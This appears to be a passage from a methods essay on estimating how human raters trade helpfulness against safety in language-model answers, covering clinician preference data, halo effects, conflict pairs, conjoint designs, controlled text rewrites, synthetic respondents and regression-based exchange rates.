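Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, checked people's overall choices against the same people's scores on individual criteria. They used MOOVE, a platform where more than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries compared answers from 13 language models without knowing which model had written them. The clinicians made 26,804 choices and also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, with negative scores for misleading or unsafe answers. The main analysis covers the 5,168 comparisons with complete data.

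| Criterion | Chosen answer scored worse | Chosen answer scored no better (ties included) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 46.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 39.0% |
| Uncertainty management | 4.0% | 45.3% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 41.5% |

In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the available criteria. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. Their figures support a milder reading of individual choices, which is that clinicians rarely went against their own safety scores but often scored both answers as equally safe. Most of the cases in the right-hand column are ties. When the two harmlessness scores differed, clinicians chose the safer answer about 93% of the time, and when the accuracy scores differed, they chose the more accurate one about 97% of the time.

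Elhassan and colleagues predicted the choices from different groups of features and measured the fit with a pseudo-R², where 0 means that the features add nothing. Accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness, which they call surface features, scored 0.588, and all the features together scored 0.731. The two groups overlap heavily, so the small gap between their scores is weak evidence of which matters more. It is also odd to call completeness a surface feature in medicine, because an answer about ibuprofen that leaves out the warning signs is both less complete and less safe.

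The case against preference leaderboards is stronger. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, had negative harmlessness scores in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama 3.3 70B ranked second to last of the twelve models listed, but only 6.8% of its ratings were negative for harmlessness. Across the twelve, preference rank and the harmlessness failure rate are almost uncorrelated. A plot in the paper gives a correlation of −0.64, which the listed figures don't reproduce. However, the models did not all face the same questions. Some had to read heart traces from images, and nearly 90% of answers on that task failed, so the failure rates don't rank the models fairly either.

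To build a safer leaderboard, Elhassan and colleagues reversed every choice in which the clinician had scored the rejected answer higher for harmlessness or accuracy, then refitted the Bradley-Terry model. Based on the published rates, they reversed roughly 4 to 6% of the choices. Several of the more cautious models moved up, and some persuasive but clinically weaker ones moved down.

That may be a reasonable rule for ranking medical models, but it should never be applied before estimating an exchange rate. Reversing the choices assumes that no gain in any other quality can make up for a lower safety score. A rater who picks the fuller ibuprofen answer, knowing that it is one point less safe, would be recorded as having picked the other one.

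### Halo effects and uneven scales

The low contradiction rates could also be explained by a halo effect, in which one good impression raises every score. A clinician who likes an answer may mark it as safe, accurate and well reasoned without checking each quality. Elhassan and colleagues found that answers that failed on accuracy or harmlessness also tended to score badly on the other criteria. Bad answers may be bad in several ways, but a halo effect would produce the same pattern. The correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness in *HelpSteer2* is ambiguous for the same reason.

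Halo effects hide trade-offs. If a rater likes answer A so much that she gives it 4 for safety instead of 3, it ties with B on safety and beats it on helpfulness. She then appears to have given up no safety by choosing A.

An experiment can separate the explanations. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a test for language models that score things. The model scores one attribute with and without a description of an unrelated attribute, and any shift in the score is a halo effect. The test is easy to adapt to people. Half the raters would see the ibuprofen advice in smooth prose, and the other half would see the same advice in clumsy prose. If the safety scores differ, raters are scoring the writing. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) describes confusing fluency with truthfulness as a halo effect.

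It also helps to have a different person score each attribute on a sample of pairs. If the correlation between attributes falls sharply, much of it came from halo effects. The chooser's own scores are still worth having for the main data, because they record what she thought she was giving up. Randomising whether raters choose or score first would show whether one task influences the other.

Raters also use scales differently. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, raters from the contractor Scale AI often called a response "better", while raters from Translated, the contractor that judged the multilingual pairs, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have trained raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. Having both groups judge the same pairs would distinguish between these explanations.

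A rater who squeezes all her scores towards the middle barely changes the exchange rate, because all the fitted weights grow by the same factor. Squeezing the scores on only one attribute distorts it more. Suppose a rater avoids the ends of the safety scale, so that her safety scores differ by half as much as they should. The fitted weight on safety doubles from 1.2 to 2.4, and the exchange rate rises from 1.5 to 3, though her choices haven't changed. If all raters score the same answers, researchers can detect this by comparing the spread of each rater's scores on each attribute. They can then remove most of the distortion by rescaling the scores to a common spread.

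## Choosing responses that make raters trade one value for another

Careful scores help little if the answers hardly differ on the values being scored. If both ibuprofen answers score 3 for safety, the choice model multiplies the safety weight by the difference between the scores, which is zero. Weights of 0, 1.2 and 12 then all predict the same choice, and collecting more pairs like this would not narrow the estimate of the weight.

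Pairs in which one answer is better at everything are only slightly more useful. Suppose one answer is a point more helpful and a point safer than the other. Weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 1.2 for safety predict that raters pick the better answer 88% of the time, but so do weights of 1 and 1, because only the sum of the weights matters here. If the better answer is two points more helpful and one point safer, the two sets of weights predict 94.3% and 95.3%, and it takes thousands of ratings to detect a difference that small.

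In the ibuprofen example, answer A is two points more helpful than B but one point less safe. This makes them a conflict pair, meaning that each response is better than the other on a different attribute. For this pair, one of the same two sets of weights predicts that raters pick A 60% of the time and the other predicts 73%, and about a hundred ratings are enough to distinguish the two.

The conflict pairs also need to vary in how much helpfulness they trade for safety. If raters pick A 60% of the time, the choice model implies that twice the helpfulness weight minus the safety weight is 0.4, which many pairs of weights satisfy. The researcher could add pairs in which one answer is one point more helpful and the other is one point safer. If raters pick the more helpful answer in these pairs 40% of the time, the helpfulness weight minus the safety weight is −0.4. Only a helpfulness weight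 of 0.8 and a safety weight of 1.2 satisfy both equations.

### Why ordinary sampling gives similar answers

Researchers usually get responses to compare by running one model several times or by asking several models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of what these methods leave out. It surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose among four answers to each. One was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers selected the other three to cover both ends and the middle of one value dimension, usually one of Inglehart and Welzel's two, traditional versus secular-rational values or survival versus self-expression.

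People's choices varied widely within each of the five countries but differed little between them. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models and used GPT-4o to judge which values the answers expressed. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. They matched the preferences of 41% of people, counting anyone whose average scores were at least as high as the lowest model scores on both dimensions. This figure excludes choices of the default answer, which makes the mismatch look larger.

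Such uniformity makes some preferences impossible to learn. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". If the model writes only secular replies, no number of ratings will show that some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith.

Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably produce more varied values. Asking one model to write all four answers together, with the instruction that they should "represent diverse values", worked much better. This method is called negatively correlated sampling because each answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Averaged across models, the share of four-answer sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% with ordinary sampling to 60% with the new instruction, even though the instruction did not mention traditional values. For survival values,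 the share rose from 30% to 53%.

To test whether this affects training, the researchers took requests from PRISM and built three datasets that differed only in where the answers came from. For each request, GPT-4o, standing in for a person with a fixed preference, picked the answer that best expressed a given value. The researchers tried to teach that value to two Llama models in four ways: showing the model ten examples in its prompt; fine-tuning it on the chosen answers; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model; and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the trained 70B model gave a more traditional answer than the original model, where 50% means it learned nothing.

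| Training method | One model, ordinary sampling | 21 models, ordinary sampling | One model, deliberately different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |

The deliberately different answers gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of four values, four methods and two models. The exception was teaching survival values to the smaller model through examples in its prompt. The experiment shows that a preference is easier to learn when the answers differ on it. Because GPT-4o both chose the answers and judged the results, the experiment does not show that real users would be happier with the trained models.

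The Community Alignment dataset applies the method to real raters. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. Raters were told to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value, so guidelines didn't settle the trade-off in advance. But raters did not score the answers on separate attributes, so someone would have to add those scores before estimating exchange rates. The instruction to write diverse answers also doesn't hold other attributes constant, so a more traditional answer may also be warmer or longer.

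### Conjoint experiments

Conjoint experiments offer that control because the researcher sets every attribute of each option, or profile. The survey in which cancer patients weighed a stoma against the risk of recurrence was one such experiment.

To build profiles, a researcher lists the attributes and the levels each can take. For the ibuprofen question, an answer might give a dose or not; include no warnings, one sentence of warnings or a full list; recommend a pharmacist or not; and have a plain or a warm tone. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible answers and 276 possible pairs, and each rater sees only a handful of the pairs. In the simplest design, a computer draws each attribute's level independently for each profile. Other designs select a smaller set of profiles in which the attributes are nearly uncorrelated. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) describes an open-source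 platform that builds such designs. It allows at most six attributes with up to four levels each, partly because people tire.

Drawing each attribute independently keeps the estimated weight on one attribute from picking up the effect of another that was left out. If the researcher randomises accuracy independently of helpfulness, the more helpful answers are no more accurate on average, so leaving accuracy out of the regression no longer inflates the weight on helpfulness.

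Political scientists usually report the average marginal component effect. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) defines it as the average change in the probability that people choose a profile when one attribute moves from a reference level to another, averaged over the other attributes. If raters pick answers with a dose 58% of the time and answers without one 42% of the time, the average effect of giving a dose is 16 percentage points. This subtraction works if earlier choices don't influence later ones and the order of the profiles makes no difference.

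The average effect of a value depends on what else varies, so it can't be treated as a weight. Suppose helpfulness and safety each take one of two values one unit apart, with all four combinations equally likely. A rater with weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 1.2 for safety then shows average effects of 16.6 and 25.4 percentage points. If safety never varied, the effect of helpfulness would be 19.0 percentage points, though her weights would be the same. The ratio of the two average effects, 1.54, is close to her true exchange rate of 1.5. But if both weights were five times as large, meaning she chose more consistently, the ratio would be 1.73 while her exchange rate stayed at 1.5. Calculating the rate from fitted weights is therefore safer, with the average effects used as a check.

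Researchers may also want to check results as they arrive and stop once they have enough data. With ordinary confidence intervals, repeated checking makes false findings more likely. Molitor and colleagues adapted intervals that stay valid however often someone checks, and stopping early often reduced the average sample size by more than a quarter.

### Why changing one attribute of a text is hard

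Most conjoint surveys show profiles as tables, so a researcher can change one cell without changing the others. According to Brauner, tables may encourage people to judge each attribute separately or to look at only one or two. A bigger drawback for AI answers is that a person choosing between "helpfulness 5, safety 3" and "helpfulness 3, safety 4" judges labels without learning what the missing point of safety would mean. Brauner's platform can turn each profile into a short text instead, but a sentence rarely affects just one attribute. Adding the dose to an answer makes it more helpful and longer, and perhaps less safe for someone with high blood pressure.

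Some of these side effects follow naturally from the change. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) defines the ideal variant as one in which the changed attribute has its normal effects on other features and everything else stays the same. Nobody can produce such variants exactly, so researchers approximate them by having a language model rewrite the answer with as few other changes as possible.

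Other side effects are accidental. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that language models learn which concepts go together in real texts, so an instruction to change one may shift others too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed how misleading these shifts can be. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether each review began with a vowel. In one example, GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and a reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the two scores would wrongly suggest that opening with a vowel had lowered the original score.

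They fix this by rewriting twice. When GPT-4o rewrote the corrected review so that it began with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites with each other, instead of with the original, therefore correctly shows that the opening letter makes no difference.

This works only if unintended changes are equally likely when the attribute is added and when it is removed, and if their effect on the score doesn't depend on the attribute. Typo correction probably meets the first condition. Warnings may not, because a model that adds a warning may also make the whole answer sound anxious, while removing the warning removes that tone from only some texts.

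Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, produce variants by strengthening a feature inside the language model as it writes. They prefer features whose presence in the text rises steadily as they turn up the strength, and whose texts another model rates as coherent. They then correct statistically for whatever else changed by holding the text's embedding constant, after subtracting the feature's share from it. Without the subtraction, this correction would remove the difference they want to measure, because the embedding also contains the feature. The subtraction reduced the error in their simulations.

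### Writing and checking variants

A researcher with one base answer can combine these ideas as follows:

1. Write each edit as a concrete instruction. "Make it safer" lets the model decide what safety means, while "add a sentence telling the reader to ask a pharmacist first" does not.
2. Have a language model make the edit and change nothing else. Then have it undo the edit in the new text, and discard the original.
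3. Combine two edits. With or without the dose, and with or without the pharmacist, gives four versions. The version with only the dose and the version with only the pharmacist should form a conflict pair. Put all four through the same number of rewrites.
4. Compare length, formatting and reading difficulty across the whole batch. A drift too small to notice in one pair shows up in the average of 200.
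5. Have people score the versions on every attribute, without telling them what changed. Give each person only one version of an answer, so that nobody can spot the edit by comparing.
6. Redo the edits that fail, and archive the prompts and all the texts, because the same prompt may produce a different text next month.

The fifth step matters most. Suppose an edit meant to add one point of safety also lowers helpfulness by a quarter of a point. The answer's value to the rater then rises by 1.2 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 1.0. A researcher who records only the added point of safety gets a safety weight of 1.0 and an exchange rate of 1.25 instead of 1.5. The researcher can still use the edit by putting the measured scores in the regression instead of the intended ones, which removes this error as long as the measured scores are accurate.

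### Synthetic respondents

A language model can write the variants, but there is reason for caution about using one to choose between them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used the rewrite-twice method to make controlled pairs and had three people judge each pair. Reward models and language models acting as judges disagreed with the human majority in about 39% of cases. The language models preferred the more flattering version roughly 75–85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

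In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (September 2026) tested synthetic respondents in conjoint experiments. They repeated 13 experimental set-ups from six published political science studies on subjects such as immigration, housing and climate agreements. Five models replaced the human participants: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two versions of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers gave each synthetic respondent one real participant's demographic details and the same profiles that participant had seen.

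The results got worse as the tests got stricter:

| What the synthetic respondents had to match | Result |
|---|---|
| How often people chose each attribute level | Passed in all 13 set-ups with all five models |
| The combinations of attributes in the chosen profiles | Every model failed in three of the six studies |
| The choices of individual participants | No model passed in any set-up tested |
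| The direction of average effects | Usually right or close to the threshold |
| The size of average effects | Often wrong by more than 5 percentage points |

An error of five points is large, because the median effect in a set of highly cited conjoint studies was about that size. Estimates also varied between models by more than sampling error would explain, but changing the temperature made little difference.

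Exchange rates depend on the results that synthetic respondents get wrong. Suppose real raters like both helpfulness and safety, with an exchange rate of 1.5, and a model simulating them gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and safety a weight of 2.4. The model gets both directions right, but its exchange rate is 3. Matching how often people choose each level is also weak evidence that a model has the right exchange rate, because Hung and colleagues point out that a model can reproduce the average liking for an attribute without reproducing what people would give up for it.

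The models may have seen the published findings during training, which would have made them perform better than they would on a new question. But Hung and colleagues left out advanced reasoning models because of their cost, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. Anyone who wants to use a model in place of human raters should first compare its exchange rate with one estimated from a few hundred human choices on the same pairs. Synthetic respondents are already useful for piloting, for instance to find pairs where nearly everyone would choose the same answer.

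### The cost of artificial conflicts

Constructed pairs make estimation easier, but the exchange rate they give may not apply to the conflicts people meet in use. In the survey behind Community Alignment, people chose between a model's default answer and three others that covered a range of values. They chose the default 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Perhaps the default already expressed values that many people liked. Or perhaps it was the better answer, because the model wrote it to answer the question and wrote the others to illustrate a point of view. If so, a choice among the other three shows which value people prefer when they can't have the answer they want most.

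Answers also tend to differ more in constructed pairs than in ordinary use. A researcher who wants a clear conflict may make one answer three points safer than the other, while the gap in ordinary use may be half a point. People's exchange rates can depend on how much of each value they already have, so a rate estimated from the large gap may be wrong for the small one. An obvious conflict may also make raters suspect that the study is about safety and choose the answer they consider responsible.

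Estimation is also difficult because attributes tend to occur together outside the laboratory. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) distinguishes an attribute's isolated effect, with the rest of the text fixed, from its natural effect, which includes whatever usually comes with it. Estimating an exchange rate between helpfulness and safety requires isolated effects, but a company that wants to know how users will react to a more cautious assistant needs the natural effect, because cautious answers may also be longer and more apologetic.

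Using only natural pairs requires a lot of scoring. If helpfulness and safety are so strongly correlated that only 14% of pairs conflict, finding 1,000 conflicting pairs means scoring about 7,000. A language model's rough scores can narrow the search, as long as people score the pairs that end up in the study.

A sensible compromise is to fit the exchange rate mostly on constructed pairs, with gaps between responses no larger than those between real answers, and set aside a few hundred natural conflict pairs as a test. If the constructed pairs give a rate of 1.5 and the natural ones give 0.9, and sampling error can't explain the difference, the researcher should report both rates and use the natural one to predict people's choices in practice.

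## Fitting a model and reading off exchange rates

Once raters have scored and chosen between enough conflict pairs, calculating an exchange rate takes subtraction, one regression and one division. The earlier examples used a rater who valued a point of safety at one and a half points of helpfulness. From here on, the example is a group of raters who care less about safety. They score answers from 0 to 4, and their pooled weights are estimated at 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, so they value a point of safety at 0.4 / 0.8, or half a point of helpfulness.

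### From choices to weights

1. For each pair, subtract answer B's scores from answer A's. On the new scale, ibuprofen answer A scores 4 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, and answer B scores 2 and 3, so the differences are +2 and −1.
2. Record a 1 if the rater chose A and a 0 if she chose B.
3. Fit a logistic regression of the choices on the differences. It finds the constant and the two weights that make the recorded choices most probable under the logistic choice model, where A's lead over B in value is:

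   constant + helpfulness weight × helpfulness difference + safety weight × safety difference

4. Divide the safety weight by the helpfulness weight.

The constant measures any tendency to favour the answer in one position. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, but Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Showing the answers in random order rules out that explanation. The constant is zero in the examples below.

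With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, ibuprofen answer A leads by 2 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.2, and raters choose it 77% of the time. In another conflict pair, A is one point more helpful but three points less safe, so it trails by 0.4 and raters choose it 40% of the time. If A is one point more helpful and two points less safe, the two answers have equal value and raters split evenly. A researcher can test an estimated exchange rate of one half by checking whether raters do split evenly on pairs like this.

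The regression estimates the weights from the choices. The natural logarithm of the odds gives A's lead in each pair, and pairs that offer different trades determine the two weights, as in the previous section. Because real data contain errors, the regression finds the weights that best fit all the pairs together. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) states the general condition that the attribute differences must span every dimension for the weights to be recovered.

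*JudgeProfile* (2026) includes a real conflict pair. All seven people who judged it found answer A warmer and answer B more direct, but three preferred A overall and four preferred B. The pair can't provide an exchange rate, because the judges recorded only which answer had more of each quality, not how much more. Answer A also breaks off before the end, which may have lost it votes.

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) describes ordered logistic regression, which can be used when raters may say they have no preference. It keeps the same difference in value but adds cut-off points. With cut-offs at −0.5 and 0.5, 67% of raters would choose ibuprofen answer A, 15% would choose B and 18% would have no preference. The same model can handle grades such as "slightly better" and "much better", and the exchange rate is still the ratio of the weights.

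An attribute can have a large weight without deciding most of the choices. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), which fits this kind of regression to choices made by language models, distinguishes an attribute's weight from its contribution to a choice, which is the weight multiplied by the difference in that attribute within the pair. In the ibuprofen pair, helpfulness contributes +1.6 and safety −0.4. In the pair with a three-point safety gap, they contribute +0.8 and −1.2, so safety decides the choice despite having half the weight.

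### Scale and units

As before, doubling both weights does not change the exchange rate. With weights of 1.6 and 0.8, raters would choose ibuprofen answer A 92% of the time instead of 77%, but a point of safety would still be worth half a point of helpfulness. Comparing safety weights across studies is therefore risky, because a difference may only mean that one group chose more consistently. Reward models have the same problem. The best model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* scored RewardBench answers from −33.5 to 2.65, so a one-point lead means little by itself.

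Changing the units changes the exchange rate. If the company scored safety from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 4, each old point would become 25 new points. The safety weight would fall to 0.016 and the rate to 0.02 points of helpfulness per point of safety, though nobody's preferences had changed. Moving from a scale of 1 to 5 to one of 0 to 4 makes no difference, because the subtraction removes the starting point.

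Transport economists routinely state their units. *Auditing and Fixing Economic Validity in Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice* (2026) defines the value of time as the weight on travel time divided by the weight on cost, and cites benchmarks of £5–20 an hour for London commuters and 50–100 Swiss francs an hour for intercity travellers in Switzerland. A rate between helpfulness and safety also needs units, such as half a point of helpfulness per point of safety, both on scales from 0 to 4, along with the definitions raters used for each point on the scales.

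Standardising an attribute also changes its units. It divides the scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary, so the weight applies to one standard deviation instead of one point. In *HelpSteer2*, the standard deviation was 1.27 for correctness but only 0.65 for coherence. If a regression on standardised scores gave the two attributes equal weights, a point of coherence would be worth almost two points of correctness. The standardised weight also depends on which responses are in the sample. If safety scores varied twice as much in the next batch, the standardised safety weight would double, even if raters' preferences stayed the same. Dividing each standardised weight by that attribute's standard deviation before taking the ratio gives the exchange rate in points.

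Some models, such as neural networks, have no weights that correspond to attributes. *Auditing and Fixing Economic Validity* approximates a rate by slightly changing the inputs one at a time and comparing the changes in the prediction. In the ibuprofen pair, an extra 0.1 points of helpfulness raises the probability of choosing A by 1.4 percentage points, and an extra 0.1 points of safety raises it by 0.7, so a point of safety is again worth half a point of helpfulness. With a more complicated model, the rate may differ from pair to pair.

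### Published weights

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, used almost exactly this recipe. They took 20,000 examples from HH-RLHF, had a language model score the responses on 13 attributes, added length, standardised the scores and fitted a logistic regression to people's choices. They did this once with scores from GPT-3.5 and once with scores from a smaller model, Flan-T5. The choices came from the same dataset both times, but some of the weights changed greatly:

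| Attribute | Weight with GPT-3.5's scores | Weight with Flan-T5's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Taking the user's context into account | 0.043 | 0.420 |

One standard deviation of factuality is worth 0.76 standard deviations of helpfulness in the first fit and 6.1 in the second. The rate between factuality and detail is much steadier, at 0.80 and 0.93. Helpfulness overlaps with most of the other attributes, so the regression can easily shift weight from helpfulness to them. Go and colleagues also used a penalty that shrinks weights to limit overfitting. This is sensible for prediction, but it can shrink one weight more than another, so anyone estimating an exchange rate should check that the ratio is similar without the penalty.

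The weights in *HelpSteer2* look more like exchange rates, but they don't measure how people trade one attribute against another. To combine the scores predicted by their 70-billion-parameter reward model, Wang and colleagues used weights of 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. They searched for the combination that best reproduced the answers in the RewardBench benchmark, some of which came from GPT-4. The ratio of 0.8 to 0.65 therefore doesn't show that anyone would give up 1.23 points of helpfulness for a point of correctness. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a model trained on helpfulness scores alone did slightly better on RewardBench than one trained on all five attributes, 93.0 against 92.4, and it needed no weighted sum.

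*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model whose weights vary with the user's request, so there is no fixed set to report. The model predicts scores on 19 objectives, and a small network computes a weight for each objective from the request. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. The researchers trained this network on ten sets of pairwise preferences, with a separate parameter for the scale. The weights therefore come from choices, but not only human ones, since *HelpSteer2* lists ArmoRM among the models trained on data generated by GPT-4.

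Models fitted to human votes mostly estimate how presentation affects people's choices. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang used votes from the site now called LMArena to estimate weights for length, headings, bold type and lists, while giving each language model its own score for everything else. Length mattered far more than the other features, though Li and colleagues warn that longer answers may also be better in ways the study didn't measure. *Search Arena* (2025) applies the same method to over 12,000 votes on AI systems that search the web. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) adds readability, vocabulary and sentence structure, using votes from a French government-backed site. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) analyses 12,249 choices between answers to scientific questions, with predictors such as the number and age of the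 citations.

None of this work estimates an exchange rate between helpfulness and safety from both human scores and human choices. The weights on broad values depend on an AI model's scores or on a benchmark, while the weights estimated from human votes cover features that are easy to count. A company that needs such a rate will probably have to estimate its own.

### Thresholds and diminishing returns

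A regression returns a ratio even when no single rate describes people's choices. This is easiest to notice when comparing pairs that have the same differences but start from different levels. In each row below, answer A is two points more helpful than B and one point less safe. The last three columns give the share of raters who choose A under three rules.

| Safety of B and A | Fixed weights | Diminishing returns | Threshold at 2 |
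|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 77% | 82% | 77% |
| 3 and 2 | 77% | 79% | 77% |
| 2 and 1 | 77% | 75% | 14% |
| 1 and 0 | 77% | 71% | 77% |

With diminishing returns, each extra point of safety matters less than the one before. The column uses a safety value of 0.8 × safety − 0.1 × safety². The first step on the scale, from 0 to 1, adds 0.7 and is worth nearly 0.9 points of helpfulness, while the last, from 3 to 4, adds only 0.1 and is worth about an eighth of a point. The average step adds 0.4, so a regression with fixed weights could still give an exchange rate of one half without showing that the rate falls as safety rises.

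To fit this model, the researcher adds the difference between the two squared safety scores to the regression. Squaring the difference between the scores instead would lose the information about how safe each answer was. Li and colleagues build diminishing returns into their measure of length by dividing the difference between two answers' lengths by their total length. An extra 20 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore counts about 17 times as much between answers of 20 and 40 tokens as between answers of 500 and 520.

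A threshold produces a sudden drop in an answer's value. In the last column, raters deduct 3 from the value of any answer that scores below 2 for safety. They accept small losses of safety above that threshold but rarely choose an answer below it over one above it. If both answers are below the threshold, the deductions cancel and the usual trade-off applies. The regression needs an extra variable that equals 1 for any answer below the threshold and 0 for the rest.

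A researcher who doesn't know which rule to expect can use a more flexible model from conjoint analysis. *ConjointNet* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard form, which gives every level of an attribute its own weight. Equal steps in weight between neighbouring levels justify a single rate, steadily shrinking steps indicate diminishing returns, and one big jump indicates a threshold. This model requires estimating four safety weights instead of one.

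Thresholds can also apply to whole answers. LMArena lets people vote that both answers are bad, and they did so in 14.7% of the English comparisons analysed in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025). The paper's model treats this vote as a third option, which people choose when neither answer reaches a minimum total value. A very helpful answer can therefore still make up for poor safety, which it couldn't do if safety had its own minimum.

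### Strict priority for one value

Some raters may always take the safer answer and consider helpfulness only when the answers are equally safe. Holding the safety gap at one point while widening the helpfulness gap can detect this. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.4 on safety, the share choosing the more helpful but less safe answer rises from 60% to 77%, 88% and 94% as the helpfulness gap grows from one point to four. Among raters who always put safety first, the share stays close to zero, apart from mistakes.

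A logistic regression handles such data badly. If raters never break the rule, the safety weight grows without limit, because a larger weight always fits slightly better. If they occasionally make mistakes, the regression gives a finite rate that depends more on how often they do so than on what they would give up. Helpfulness can't differ by more than four points on this scale, so any rate above four favours the safer answer in every pair, exactly as strict priority does.

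A better model estimates only how often raters pick the safer answer when a pair differs in safety, and fits a helpfulness weight as usual when the safety scores are equal. The researcher can then test whether this model or the one with fixed weights better predicts choices held back from the fitting. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers who build value-aware software have used both approaches, some weighting the values and others putting them in strict order.

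Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of model can matter a great deal. They used 15.2 million choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. A model with fixed weights predicted 71.9% of choices correctly, and a neural network that allowed other patterns predicted 78.9%. On a smaller dataset about cars, accuracy also rose, from 61.8% to 68.8%, but a measure of how well the models ranked the options barely changed (0.659 and 0.661). Better prediction doesn't show which rule people followed, so a researcher still has to specify rules based on strict priorities and thresholds and test each one.

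### Rates that depend on the request

Safety probably matters more in an answer about ibuprofen than in a birthday poem. Suppose the helpfulness weight is always 0.8, while the safety weight is 0.8 for medical requests and 0.2 for all others. A point of safety is then worth one point of helpfulness in medical answers and a quarter of a point elsewhere. If a third of the pairs are medical, a single regression on all the pairs gives a safety weight of about 0.4 and an exchange rate of about one half, which is wrong for both groups.

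The request's type can't enter the regression by itself, because both answers respond to the same request and the subtraction removes it. The researcher has to multiply it by an attribute difference. Here the researcher would add a variable equal to the safety difference for medical pairs and zero for other pairs. Its weight would be 0.6, the extra importance of safety in medical answers.

A weight can differ between settings even if the exchange rate doesn't. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports a weight of 1.04 on reasoning and nuance across all conversations but 0.77 in unguided ones. People may have cared less about reasoning in unguided conversations, or their choices there may have been more random, which would shrink every weight by the same factor. To tell which, we need to compare the ratio of this weight to another attribute's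 weight, since randomness alone wouldn't change the ratio.

Caoui's model lets the weights vary with the text of each request, which it summarises in three numbers chosen for their link with people's preferences. Caoui found that complex language made answers more attractive in maths and coding, but less attractive in most requests for practical guidance. Randomness can't explain this reversal, because making choices more or less random can change the size of a weight but not its sign.

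ArmoRM goes further and sets new weights for every request. Its designers wanted safety to count heavily when a request could easily lead to an unsafe answer, and very little in a maths problem. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes software for examining reward models, warns that any single summary of these changing weights would be misleading. An accurate report would give an exchange rate for each kind of request that matters to the company, along with how common each kind is.

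### Refusals to trade

Some people object to being asked for a rate at all. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "taboo trade-offs" for exchanges, such as a human life for money, in which people treat one side as sacred and may take offence at the comparison itself. This differs from strict priority, where a rater is willing to compare two answers but always puts safety first.

A task that forces everyone to choose hides such objections. In *Measuring Lay Reactions to Personal Data Markets* (2021), many participants refused to put a price on their personal data when they had the option. A rating task can offer a similar option, such as "I don't think these should be weighed against each other", separate from "no preference" and "both are bad". If a trade-off is taboo, refusals should cluster in conflicts between particular values and stay common no matter how much of the less sacred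 value is offered.

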